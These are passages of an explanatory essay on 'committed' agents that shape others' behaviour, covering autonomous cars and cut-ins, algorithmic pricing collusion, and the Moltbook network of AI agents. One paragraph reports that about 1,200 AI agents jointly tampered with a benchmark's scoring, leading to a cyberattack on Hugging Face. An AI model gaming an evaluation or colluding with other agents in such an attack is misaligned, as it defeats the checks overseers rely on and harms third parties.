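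Cut-ins can still benefit traffic as a whole. In simulations with 200 vehicles, *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that large gaps reduced the number of cars a road could carry, and that the road carried the most cars when human drivers could change lanes to fill those gaps. Drivers who cut in therefore recover some of the capacity lost to the gaps that smoothing cars leave.

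Drivers may also treat automated cars differently from human-driven ones. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used recordings from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, to compare 706 cut-ins in front of Waymo cars with 3,172 in front of human drivers nearby. Waymo's cars drive cautiously and don't contest a gap, though they weren't being used to smooth traffic.

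| Measure | In front of a Waymo car | In front of a human driver |
|---|---:|---:|
| Median gap left to the car behind | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed advantage of the car cutting in | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

Drivers typically left two metres less space when cutting in front of Waymo cars, although the very closest cut-ins were rarer. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers either exploit a car they know will give way or correctly judge that it is safer to cut in front of. They count the cutting-in drivers' larger speed advantage as a sign of exploitation. But a faster car pulls away after it cuts in, so its driver can safely accept a smaller gap. Alhuraish and colleagues still found a difference when they compared cars that were cut off at similar speeds, but this doesn't rule out an effect of the speed advantage.

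The study also measures how close the cut-ins were, which is weak evidence of how often drivers chose to cut in front of a Waymo car. Evidence from other studies is mixed. Alhuraish and colleagues cite a field experiment by Soni and colleagues in which people accepted smaller gaps in front of an automated car and followed it more closely. On a US freeway, however, drivers didn't cut in or tailgate significantly more when a research car looked self-driving than when it looked ordinary.

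In a simulation for Georgia DOT, the state's transport department, aggressive drivers near an exit looked for the farthest automated car they could reach and forced their way in front of it. They saved time at the expense of the automated cars and the other human drivers. These drivers were programmed to behave this way, so the simulation can't show how many real drivers would single out automated cars.

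### Fixed prices and a learning rival

Two sellers face a prisoner's dilemma because both earn more if both keep prices high, but each gains by undercutting the other. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved that prices can stay high without threats, such as starting a price war against a rival that undercuts. Economists have usually explained high prices by such threats. In the paper's model, one seller uses a no-regret learning algorithm, and the other can use a fixed pricing policy that never responds to the first.

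Suppose two sellers with no costs compete for one customer a day, who will pay up to $100 and buys from the cheaper seller. The fixed seller picks its price at random, charging $100 on 60% of days and $50 on the rest. If the learner charges $99, it sells on 60% of days and earns an average of $59.40 a day. If it charges $49, it sells every day but earns only $49. The learner therefore settles on $99. Customers pay an average of $79.40, whereas competition would have pushed the price towards zero.

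The fixed seller earns $20 a day on average, much less than the learner but far more than it would in a price war. The randomness is essential, because if the fixed seller charged $100 every day, the learner would still charge $99 and take every customer. By sometimes charging $50, the fixed seller makes some sales while leaving the learner a reason to keep its price high.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' result holds more generally, for any no-regret learner and any policy that earns the second seller at least as much as random pricing would. If the fixed seller in the example chose any price from $0 to $100 with equal probability, the learner would charge $50, the fixed seller would earn $12.50 a day, and customers would pay $37.50 on average.

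This is one of the clearest cases of a committed agent changing a learner's behaviour through the learner's own rewards, but it is a theorem about a simplified market. Assad, Clark and colleagues provide field evidence from German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). Where two stations competed locally, margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software. The researchers inferred adoption from changes in how stations set prices, and they couldn't see whether the software followed a fixed policy or kept learning. Their result therefore doesn't test the theorem directly, but it also doesn't support the idea that one algorithmic seller can raise prices across a local market by itself.

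In a market like this, stable cooperation among sellers harms their buyers. Cooperation could also harm others in shared deployments. Agents that restrain their use of a common credit pool help its other users, but agents that restrain their bids in an auction for computing time reduce the provider's revenue. An operator therefore has to consider who would lose from cooperation before committing its agents to it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include strategies without threats, so a firm that commits an agent to never undercutting rivals could also face legal questions.

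### Who replies to whom on Moltbook

Moltbook is probably the closest real counterpart to the networks in the simulations, because its members are AI agents that act for different people. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) mapped the replies among 5,981 agents. The average agent had replied to 11.7 others, but the median agent had replied to only one, so a few very active agents account for much of the conversation. Replies were received more evenly than they were sent, with the median agent receiving them from six others.

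Other measures of inequality are more extreme. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.779 for posts and 0.935 for karma, the platform's score for approval. The coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one agent has everything. It would be 0.935 if 6.5% of agents shared all the karma equally and the rest had none.

Well-connected agents (hubs) on Moltbook also tend to interact with poorly connected ones. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports the same pattern and finds that inequality comes more from who receives attention than from how intensively pairs interact. On such a network, the position of committed agents should matter a great deal, as it did in the naming game, where far fewer committed agents were needed when they were hubs. But a new agent has to attract attention before it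 can become a hub.

The network looks much less suitable for tit-for-tat. Of the 63,246 pairs of agents with any replies between them, only about one in nine had replied in both directions, so an agent would rarely get the chance to reward or punish a partner's last move. A reputation system could make up for this, but karma measures approval, which an agent can earn without cooperating.

Replying to a post also requires no real sacrifice, so these measurements don't show whether agents would give up credits or computing time for one another. Passaro and colleagues mention two cases in which agents did more than talk. In Emergence World, a continuously running environment, groups of dozens of agents created and maintained shared institutions. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together to tamper with the scoring of a benchmark,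 which led to a successful cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Large groups of agents can evidently cooperate without planted committed cooperators, including on projects that people would want to stop.

### Who pays for committed agents

Public research money paid for the committed minority in Nashville, through a project sponsored by the Department of Energy. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* describes how several teams planned and ran the test. Most of the cars were standard models that later went back to their manufacturers, so Lee and colleagues kept the changes to them small and easy to undo. The test showed that a committed minority can work on an open road, but it wasn't designed to show whether anyone would maintain one there.

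A private owner has little reason to do so, because most of the benefit goes to other people. If a smoothing car saves 10% of the fuel of each of the 24 cars behind it, together they save 2.4 times what one car uses. The owner receives none of that saving, but a road authority could pay the owner's entire fuel bill and the public would still save more than it spent. A platform could likewise pay operators for agents that prevent its shared resources from running out, if it could check what the agents did.

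Commitment is more likely to last without a subsidy if committed agents earn at least as much as they would otherwise. In the volunteer's dilemma with one volunteer needed, a committed agent earned as much on average as it would have as an ordinary agent. In the pricing example, the fixed seller gained by keeping its policy. By contrast, the undisclosed bots in Kunming would have lost money if their payoffs had been real. Commercial pressure could therefore keep a fixed policy in place longer if it harms buyers than if it helps everybody.

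Losses can also lead an operator to change the policy. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars keep an extra buffer of at least two metres to allow for closer cut-ins. The larger gap would be safer but may invite more drivers to cut in. An operator could instead make its cars yield less often, which would discourage cut-ins but also make the cars less cooperative. Either change would make the cars slow learners that adapt to other drivers over months.

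### How long committed agents last

Operators can change a policy much faster than that. Lee and colleagues designed their system so that they could choose a controller using data from tests that had ended less than 24 hours earlier, so an agent's policy may be fixed for only a day at a time.

Suppose a platform has 1,000 agents and needs 200 of them to be committed, the 20% share that worked in the Q-learning experiment with reputations. If 5% of the committed agents become ordinary each month, operators have to replace ten a month indefinitely to keep 200. If they start with 400 and replace none, the number falls below 200 after 14 months. By then the ordinary agents may have adopted the cooperative rule and no longer need the committed ones. Traffic waves returned within minutes after the controlled car went back to normal driving, so on highways replacement would have to continue for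 as long as anyone wanted smooth traffic.

Software agents also tend to leave together, because one update can change every agent that a firm runs. If a single firm runs all 200 and has a 20% chance of withdrawing within a year, the platform has an 80% chance of still having enough agents after a year. If five such firms split the 200 and decide independently, that chance falls to 33%, because all five have to stay. Splitting the agents makes a complete loss very unlikely, but cooperation that depends on a critical mass may collapse well before the last firm leaves.

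Spreading the committed agents across firms therefore helps only if the platform has more of them than it needs. If each of the five firms runs 67, the platform can lose any two firms and still have 201, and the chance of having enough after a year rises to 94%. This takes 335 committed agents instead of 200, so a third of the platform's agents would have to be committed to reliably keep a fifth in place.
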